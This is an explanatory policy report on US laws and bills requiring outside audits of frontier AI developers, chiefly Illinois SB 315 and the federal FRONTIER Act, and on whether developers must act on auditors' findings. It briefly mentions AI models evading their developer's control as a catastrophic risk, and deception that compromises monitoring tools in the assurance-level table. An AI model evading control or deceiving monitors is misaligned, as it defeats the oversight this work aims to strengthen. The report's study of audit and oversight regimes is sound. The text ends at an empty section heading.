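# Mandatory audits of frontier AI developers without a duty to fix what they find

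## What an audit requirement obliges a company to do

An AI audit requirement legally obliges a company that builds AI models to let an outside body examine how it manages the models' risks. In the United States, laws and bills of this kind apply to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of these companies have already written a safety framework, a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement and Congress is considering one. In December 2026 the White House said that AI labs would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according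 to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

A law can require a company to hire an auditor without requiring it to act on what the auditor finds. Suppose a developer's framework provides for a filter that blocks questions about making viruses more dangerous. An auditor discovers that the filter runs on the public chatbot but not on a version of the model that the company rents to business customers. Installing it there would take that version offline for six weeks. The auditor records the gap as a finding (a deficiency) and recommends a corrective action (a specific change). If the law requires only an audit, the developer has met its duty once it has hired the auditor, opened its records and, where the law says so, published the report, and it can leave the filter off. If the law also requires action, the developer must get the filter running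 by some date or at least justify its refusal, and someone has the power to act against it if it does neither. Another rule may make the missing filter unlawful, but then that rule compels the repair, not the audit requirement.

Companies sometimes fix problems voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. The wider public record is much less encouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) examined 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific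 and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. The count is probably somewhat unfair to the companies, since it includes a fix only if the company announced it and tied it to the finding. Still, it is a problem that outsiders can't tell a developer that quietly repaired its model from one that did nothing.

### From audit to change

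Getting from an audit to a safer product involves a standard, access for the auditor, a finding, a report, someone to receive it, a response from the company, a check on the fix, and a sanction. A law can provide for all of these or only some.

The auditor needs a standard to measure the company against. Without one, the auditor can report that the filter is missing but can't call that a deficiency. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulation contains few substantive standards, and that companies must generally have some safety policy but largely decide its content themselves. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works this way by design. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what the companies claim. A company that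 writes its own standard can also lower it, so the developer in the example could get rid of the audit finding by deleting a sentence from its framework. The radio programme Here & Now reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that, according to an outside review, the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

What an auditor can find depends on what it can access. An auditor who sees only the public chatbot can truthfully report that its filter works without learning anything about the company's other systems. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining a company's most visible system and treating it as representative of the rest. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer has a large say in what outsiders see. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model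 Forum, the industry's own association, describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which in practice lets the developer choose when and how deeply assessors test. Key companies have since committed to give outside evaluators access to their operations, though Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) treats the usefulness of the results as an open question.

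Even when auditors have access, they may not record a finding, for several reasons that Homewood and colleagues list. Auditors want to keep large clients. Employees may hold back from an outsider because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. If a commitment is vague enough, a reviewer may declare that compliance is impossible to determine.

A written finding then has to reach someone who can act on it. Homewood and colleagues set out a company's options for disclosure, from total silence to a detailed public report with planned follow-up actions, and warn that without outside accountability a company may lack incentives to make repairs. Under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, the board and relevant executives receive the full report, regulators receive it in some cases, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has attested is fair. A board can order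 the filter installed, but it also wants the revenue from the business version. Customers can only stop using the product, and a regulator may or may not have the power to require the filter.

Voluntary practice demands little of a company in response to an audit's findings. Homewood and colleagues consider three policies for a developer that fails a review: delay no releases, delay some until it complies in key areas, or delay some until it complies everywhere. They think a "minimalist" approach, which includes delaying no releases, is achievable for a company's first review, but concede that it creates no strong incentive to address the findings. A law can demand more. The mildest requirement is "comply or explain", under which the company must either adopt a recommendation or give its reasons for refusing.

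Remediation means that the company has carried out the corrective action and the deficiency is gone, so a promise to fix something does not count. Homewood and colleagues note that a company that cannot release a model until it complies has a reason to choose a quick, inadequate repair. If no one returns to test the business version, a letter stating that the filter is now running is enough to close the case.

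The last step is the sanction, which might be a fine, a corrective order (a binding government instruction to make a specific change, backed by penalties or a court), or stop power (the legal authority to suspend or refuse a product, model or production line). Without any of these, a company can reply that it disagrees with the finding and carry on. Strength at one step does little to make up for a gap at another. For example, even a ruinous fine is useless if the auditor never saw the business version.

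### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the framework and safeguards would reduce risk enough if the developer followed them perfectly.

A company with a weak framework can easily pass the compliance audit. Homewood and colleagues give a mock checklist for one objective, keeping a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The auditor marks yes or no for items such as two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A developer could get a yes on every item even if the safety case was wrong from the start, because no item tests the argument itself. Vague commitments also make the audit easier to pass. If the developer in the example had promised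 only "appropriate safeguards" for business customers, the absence of a filter might not be a breach. Companies therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, since exact ones expose them to more findings.

The companies' own commitments differ on whether outsiders check compliance with a safety framework or the adequacy of safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI committed to outside stress tests of its safeguards, which bear on adequacy, but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework. The Emirati company G42 committed to the most, with annual compliance audits as well as outside advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mentioned outside expertise without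 committing to an independent audit.

Compliance audits require less discretion from the auditor than adequacy assessments do. Penalties are also easier to defend, because the company can hardly complain about a standard it wrote. An adequacy assessment requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no settled answer. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals under which governments would set a limit on risk and private institutions would work out efficient ways to stay below it.

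### What a licence for auditors controls

Licensing auditors is one response to doubts about them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license private adequacy assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs).

The doubts are reasonable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, and some outside evaluators had funding from developers whose models they were helping to evaluate.

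A licensing authority can demand expertise and set conditions for independence. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, fees not to depend on the result, and people who move between auditors and developers to observe cooling-off periods. They note that other fields consider an auditor's independence threatened when a single client provides around 10% or 15% of its annual fees, a limit that may be hard to keep with so few frontier developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw the credentials of those who did bad work.

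All of this power applies to the auditor. In the example, the auditor was competent and independent and found the missing filter, so the licensing authority has no complaint against anyone, even though the filter is still off. Licensing makes findings more accurate and more believable, which may well increase the pressure on a developer, but the licensing authority would need a separate power to control the developer's conduct.

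### When a company fixes a finding

A simple condition describes the choice that a self-interested company faces. It fixes a finding when

*C* < *pS* + *qL*

Here *C* is the cost of the fix, including staff time and lost sales. *S* is the cost of the sanction to the company, such as a fine, a court award or the income lost while a product is suspended. *p* is the probability of that sanction if the company does not fix the problem. *L* is the commercial and reputational loss from not fixing it, such as lost customers, and *q* is the probability of that loss. *pS* is therefore the expected cost of the sanction, and *qL* is the expected commercial and reputational loss.

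Using invented figures, suppose that installing the missing filter means six weeks offline, at a cost of $40 million. The company estimates a 10% chance that customers learn of the gap and take away $100 million of business, so *qL* is $10 million. With no sanction, it leaves the filter off. A certain fine of $1 million raises the right-hand side to only $11 million, so the company still leaves it off. If the sanction is instead a 10% chance that a regulator suspends the whole model, at a cost of $500 million, the right-hand side rises to $60 million and the company installs the filter.

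Leverage is a regulator's ability to make a company do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. Here it is the amount the regulator's powers add to the right-hand side, which is *pS* plus any increase in *qL* that comes from forcing the company to publish. No leverage is needed when a fix costs less than the loss the company already expects in the market. The company will then act as soon as the auditor points out the problem, so a bare audit requirement is enough. Findings that are expensive to fix are harder, and in AI the expense often comes from delay. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a six-week delay is more than a third of the interval.

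An audit can slightly strengthen a company's incentive to fix problems even where the audit law has no penalty for inaction. Homewood and colleagues point out that if a review shows a company knew of a potential harm and failed to respond appropriately, it may help to establish negligence later in court. A written finding can therefore raise *pS* through the general law, but it can also give the company a reason to prefer that problems go unrecorded.

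The condition leaves out harm to everyone else, except to the extent that courts, regulators or customers penalize the company for it. This is a large omission for catastrophic risks, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, while the damage from a pandemic or a major cyberattack could be far greater. Some fixes that are well worth making for society will therefore look unprofitable to the developer. Managers who care about safety for its own sake may make them anyway, so a legal duty to act matters most where managers do not.

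### What a frontier AI audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of such an audit. They define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security failures such as model theft, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the whole company, including its models and surrounding software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and how. A narrow audit can be correct about the system it covers and still mislead about the company, for instance when a model's public interface is secure but the servers that store the model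 are not.

Auditors could do this work at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are rough estimates from Brundage and colleagues in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible already |
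| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to system internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves collusion | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
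| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 audit of the public chatbot would probably miss the unfiltered business version in the example. An AAL-2 audit would be more likely to find it, if the auditors sampled that version.

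The levels measure how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A higher level also doesn't oblige the company to do more about the result. At every level, the report recommends fixes, and the developer may make repairs before publication. Certificates that lapse when a system changes materially could put some pressure on the company, as could governments that refuse to buy unaudited AI for uses such as health and defence. Both work through the threat of lost sales, so they put little pressure on a developer that sells nothing to those buyers.

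## Illinois: an annual audit with a published report

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

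The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms its users one at a time, however many it harms.

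### The auditor and the report

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois does not license these auditors, and the Act does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

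The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act does not mention staff interviews or tests that the auditor runs on the model, so an auditor who wants either will have to argue that the general wording covers it.

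The audit covers only Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which come under other sections.

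The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale, and any recommendations for improving the policies and processes that ensure compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff and given them enough authority;
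- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages conflicts;
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part. A company can keep every promise in its framework for a year because one conscientious manager kept reminding everyone, and a statement of compliance alone would not show how fragile its compliance was.

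### Who sees the findings

The developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

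The attorney general and the agency can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to hold some unredacted copies, since it exempted those copies from freedom of information requests, but it didn't give officials a way to get them. The attorney general could perhaps obtain the full report through a lawsuit, but that wouldn't help much if the redactions concealed the grounds for suing.

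Because the redaction rules are part of Section 10, the auditor can check whether the developer has redacted too much from its other documents. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so no audit could examine those redactions until the following year.

### Does any clause make the developer follow a recommendation?

No. The Act does not even require the developer to answer one.

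Recommendations appear in Section 10(d), which requires the developer to hire the auditor, provide access, and keep and publish the report. The report must give the reason for any deviation, which accounts for what the company has already done. A "comply or explain" rule would also require the company to justify rejecting a recommendation. The recommendations concern the company's processes for complying with Section 10, so they may have little to do with whether its safeguards are strong enough.

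Section 10(b) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but the developer need not consider the audit when it does so. It must publish a justification if it makes a material change, but not if it leaves the framework unchanged. Section 10(f) prohibits materially false statements about compliance, so a developer that has ignored a recommendation cannot claim to have adopted it, though it is free not to mention the recommendation at all.

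Section 18 bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state cannot apply this ban because of a bad audit.

The Act requires more follow-up on employee reports than on audit findings. Under Section 20, if a safety employee anonymously reports a serious danger, the developer must give them monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done about the danger. It must also generally share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. The Act has no equivalent requirements for audit findings, and does not require the developer to show the audit report to its board.

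Section 25 lists what the attorney general can penalize:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document;
- making a prohibited false statement;
- failing to have the audit done;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ignoring a recommendation is not among the violations that carry a penalty. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

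The last item on the list still gives some findings legal force. Section 10(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so an auditor who finds that the developer broke a commitment in it has found evidence of a violation. Breaking that commitment would be illegal even without an audit. A developer could also make an auditor's recommendations binding by promising in its framework to carry them out, though few seem likely to do so.

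### A skipped test and a test never promised

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company skips the test for one model to meet a launch date. The auditor records a material deviation and recommends running the test now and blocking future releases until someone confirms that the test has been done.

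The attorney general can sue because the company failed to comply with its framework. If the company also published a statement that it had done the test, that is probably a second violation. But the Act provides only for money penalties. It does not let the attorney general order the test or take the model off the market. The company could pay the penalty, keep selling the untested model, and delete the promise from its framework, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. If it left the promise in place and skipped the test again, it would risk a penalty of up to $3 million.

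These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the audit duty to apply, earns $1 million in about 18 hours and $3 million in a little over two days. If the virus test would delay a major launch by several weeks, avoiding the penalty is unlikely to be enough to make the test worth running.

Suppose instead the framework says only that the company assesses biological capabilities "using appropriate methods", without promising the test. The auditor may think this reckless, but the company has done what its framework says, so the auditor has no deviation to record. Section 10(a) requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. The auditor could raise the missing test when discussing internal controls, but does not have to.

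Here the attorney general can use the Act only if the company has done something else wrong, such as omitting one of the ten required topics from its framework or misleading the public about how thoroughly it tests. Otherwise the attorney general would need another law. Section 30 leaves other laws intact, and state officials do use them against AI companies. In the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition responding to a security breach asserted that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

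Frameworks are often unclear about what the developer has promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. On OpenAI's reading, the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. An auditor could have established what OpenAI did before the release more easily than what it had promised to do.

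### California, New York and a bill for accredited verifiers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* impose nearly the same framework duty as the Illinois law, including the duty to comply with the framework, but neither requires an audit. Both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

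Attorneys general in those states could therefore also sue over the skipped virus test, if they found out about it. In the condition for fixing a finding, Illinois has raised *p*, the probability of a sanction, and left *S*, the size of the sanction, at the level New York had already set. The Illinois audit may raise *p* in the other states too, because their officials can read the published report. A developer that uses one framework nationwide could then face a penalty of up to $1 million in each of the three states for a first violation.

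The Illinois requirement may also influence federal law. A developer can satisfy the Act by following a federal standard that the Illinois agency has designated as equivalent, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that any such standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the Act's. This provision would be of little use if Congress overrode state laws altogether.

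A11636, a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in July 2026, would add an annual outside check to the RAISE Act. The developer would hire a "third party verifier" to do it. From 2029, verifiers would need accreditation from the state office that administers the Act. The office could revoke accreditation, and could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave the verifier.

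| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | New York bill A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 | Not enacted when introduced in July 2026 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, by an unlicensed auditor | Yes, by an accredited verifier from 2029 |
| What the public sees of it | – | – | Summary and redacted report | Summary only |
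| What officials see of it | – | – | Redacted report | Unredacted report on request |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $1 million; $1 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |
| Duty to follow the auditor's recommendations | – | – | No | No |

A11636 would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois audit. The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements were consistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. The verifier would also have to identify in its report where the framework needs more clarity and detail, which would have been useful in the OpenAI dispute. But the developer would not have to supply the missing detail. The bill adds penalties for violating its verification requirements, and those requirements do not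 include acting on the verifier's findings.

### The incentive to promise less

Josephine Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law rewards frameworks designed to minimize findings of non-compliance rather than to minimize catastrophic risk. An audit like the one in Illinois could strengthen that incentive by making it more likely that a company that breaks an ambitious promise is caught. A developer that promised the virus test and missed it once has a violation on its public record, while one that never promised the test passes.

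Schwab wants assessors to judge whether the framework itself is adequate, check the developer's capability tests independently, and test its safeguards by attacking them. She admits that there is no authoritative standard for adequacy yet, so she proposes putting the requirement into the statute and having regulators write minimum criteria afterwards.

The fines are probably too small to account for much of this incentive. A published deviation could cost a company more, through lawsuits and lost customers, and defenders of the audit can point to the same publicity as its main benefit. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings may be used as evidence in enforcement actions or litigation. Fisher Phillips advises businesses in Illinois to check diligently whether their AI vendors comply. Weakening a framework also attracts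 attention, because the developer has to publish and justify the change.

This reply is fairly persuasive about the skipped test, but much less so about the test that nobody promised, because there is no deviation to publish. A customer could compare two companies' frameworks and notice that only one includes a virus test, but they wouldn't need an audit to do so, because the frameworks are already public. Companies can also remove promises from their frameworks before the first audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest a trial audit to identify and address problems before the legal duty begins. A developer that finds a broken promise this way can start keeping it or remove it from the framework before the official audit.

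Legislators may learn the most from the audit reports. From January 2029, the Illinois agency must report to legislators every year and may recommend changes to the Act. If auditors keep making the same recommendations to the same companies, legislators will have a strong argument for requiring those companies to respond.

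## The FRONTIER Act: a licensed assessor and a duty to respond

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the Illinois law by adding a licensed assessor to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The developer would have to reply in writing to the assessor's recommendations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan announced a revised version in November, without Obernolte.

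A few phrases in the July text determine whether a developer could lawfully refuse a recommendation, and the drafters may not have chosen all of them carefully.

### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts companies by size. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
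| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain an IVO to assess adequacy |

The Illinois threshold depends on revenue alone. A company that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned $51 million in three years would be subject to the federal audit but not the Illinois one. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, license the IVOs and receive the reports. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

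The compliance audit in section 4(c) closely resembles the one in Illinois, down to the ban on fees that depend on the result, but it is stronger. The auditor gets access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. A developer that redacts a published report must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Penalties run to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can also ask a court for an injunction, so a court could order a developer to run the virus test that it had promised but skipped. SB 315 does not allow this. Developers still don't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, though, and the audit puts little pressure on a developer that never promised the test.

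### What the assessor would judge

Under section 5, the IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. This assessment is meant to catch missing tests that the developer never promised to run. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay or withhold an unfavorable one.

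The bill also gives the IVO a standard. Safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model passes when

*B* > *R*

where *B* is the expected value of the benefits and *R* is the expected catastrophic harm that remains once the safeguards are in place.

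This is an odd way to choose safeguards because it compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion of benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $4 trillion disaster, so *R* is $40 billion. Installing the missing filter from the earlier example would cost the developer $40 million and halve the chance of disaster, which is worth $20 billion to everyone else. But the model passes without the filter because its benefits already exceed *R*. The bill describes an IVO's corrective actions as those "necessary" to reach an acceptable level, so on a literal reading the IVO has nothing to recommend. A strict IVO could answer that safeguards must "ensure" that the benefits exceed the harm, which calls for a margin of error. But most people would consider the $60 billion difference a decent margin.

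The test also becomes easier to pass as models become more useful. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or over how many years, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Each licence applicant proposes its own methods and gets a licence only if the Under Secretary finds them adequate. Two IVOs could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

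The standard is still an improvement on the one in Illinois, where the auditor can judge a company only against its own promises. The bill roughly follows Josephine Schwab's suggestion for New York. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment.

The first assessment could take much longer. The duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, and the duty would never begin if no suitable organization applied. If the rules took six months and the first licence another six, the largest developers could wait until two years after enactment to hire one.

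### A refusal, from March 1 to March 31

Suppose the bill has become law and the missing filter comes up again. This time the IVO judges that the model's risks outweigh its benefits as long as business customers can use it unfiltered, and it recommends installing the filter.

- **March 1, 2029.** The IVO sends its assessment report to the developer and the Under Secretary.
- **March 15.** This is the developer's deadline for telling the IVO, in writing, what it has done or intends to do to implement the recommendation. It replies that it will watch business customers' accounts for suspicious use and leave the filter off.
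- **March 22.** The IVO must give a signed opinion within seven days of receiving the reply. It writes that watching accounts is inadequate, because a customer could get the dangerous answer before anyone noticed.
- **March 31.** The developer must have sent the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, which includes its framework, a summary of the IVO's main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the March 1 assessment.

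On April 1 the filter is still off, and the bill does not require anyone to do anything about it. The Under Secretary knows that the developer has rejected a fix that a licensed expert considers necessary. She may order an ad hoc assessment of whether the developer has implemented the recommendation, which would confirm that it hasn't. The IVO must report again by September 1, and the developer then has another 14 days to reply.

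The public would know less than the Under Secretary. The developer has to publish the assessment report, which contains the recommendation, but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. A customer reading the developer's website in April could therefore reasonably assume the company was installing the filter. State attorneys general who opt in receive the assessment reports but do not automatically receive the post-assessment report. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests.

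The bill requires the reply only to describe actions, not to give reasons, so the duty is weaker than "comply or explain". The developer sends the reply to the IVO. After a regular assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion of the reply but, perhaps by oversight, not the reply itself. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation.

A developer might instead promise on March 15 to install the filter by June and then fail to do so. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that a statement in the post-assessment report was no longer accurate. The developer would then have seven days to describe its plans again, the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion, and both documents would reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplemental report. This process would reveal broken promises fairly quickly,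 but it would lead only to another round of reports and responses.

### Is refusing a recommendation illegal?

The FRONTIER Act probably doesn't require developers to carry out corrective actions. The best evidence is the penalty clause, section 5(p)(2), which covers developers that fail to retain an IVO, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain an ad hoc assessment or publish what they must. It also covers material misrepresentations and omissions in a post-assessment report, but not failure to carry out a corrective action. A developer would risk up to $1 million a day if it sent no reply by March 15, but apparently no penalty if it replied on time and then did nothing useful.

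The list seems to contain mistakes. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers, but leaves out subsections (l) and (n), which require developers to keep records and show officials the unredacted assessment. Elsewhere, the bill cites its definitions by letter although they are numbered. An omission from the list is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a more carefully drafted bill. But even if the letters were corrected, refusing the IVO's recommendations would not be a violation, because no subsection requires the developer to implement them.

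The licensing rules even cover cases where a client refuses to take corrective action. They protect the IVO if the client suffers a safety failure because the client did not "implement such corrective actions", but they set no consequence for the client.

A lawyer arguing that refusal is illegal would have four phrases to work with:

- Section 5(g) requires the developer to describe what it has done or will do "to implement" the recommendations, which assumes that it will implement them. But the IVO must then judge whether the developer's chosen actions are adequate. That step would make little sense if the law already required the recommended action.
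- Section 5(b) applies the section's "corrective action obligations" to models in internal use. This is the strongest of the four, since legislators do not usually refer to obligations that don't exist, and violating 5(b) does carry a penalty. The sentence extends obligations to internal use, however, and does not create any. The phrase could simply refer to the duty to describe corrective action.
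- Section 3(c)(4) tells the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only IVOs hold licences under the bill and the paragraph belongs to a list of rules about licensing them, so the corrective action is probably the IVO's own.
- Section 3(c)(2) asks applicants for a licence to propose a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action and assessing whether developers implement it. To prescribe is stronger than to recommend, but a word in an application form is a weak basis for a penalty of $1 million a day.

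Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the duty to retain an IVO, the IVO's access and the daily penalties, but does not mention a duty to implement recommendations. Courts also tend to be reluctant to punish a company for breaching a duty that a statute never states. The Attorney General could still sue to test whether the duty exists, and a cautious general counsel might have the company install a cheap filter to avoid becoming the test case. This uncertainty is less likely to persuade a company to accept an expensive fix.

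The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. Section 3(b) lets her set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If she required each very large developer to promise in its framework to carry out its IVO's recommendations, a developer that refused one would violate its framework, which section 4 penalizes. A developer would surely challenge such a rule as an attempt to add a duty that Congress left out. It could quote Trahan's office, which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow" in its summary.

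### What else could push a developer to act

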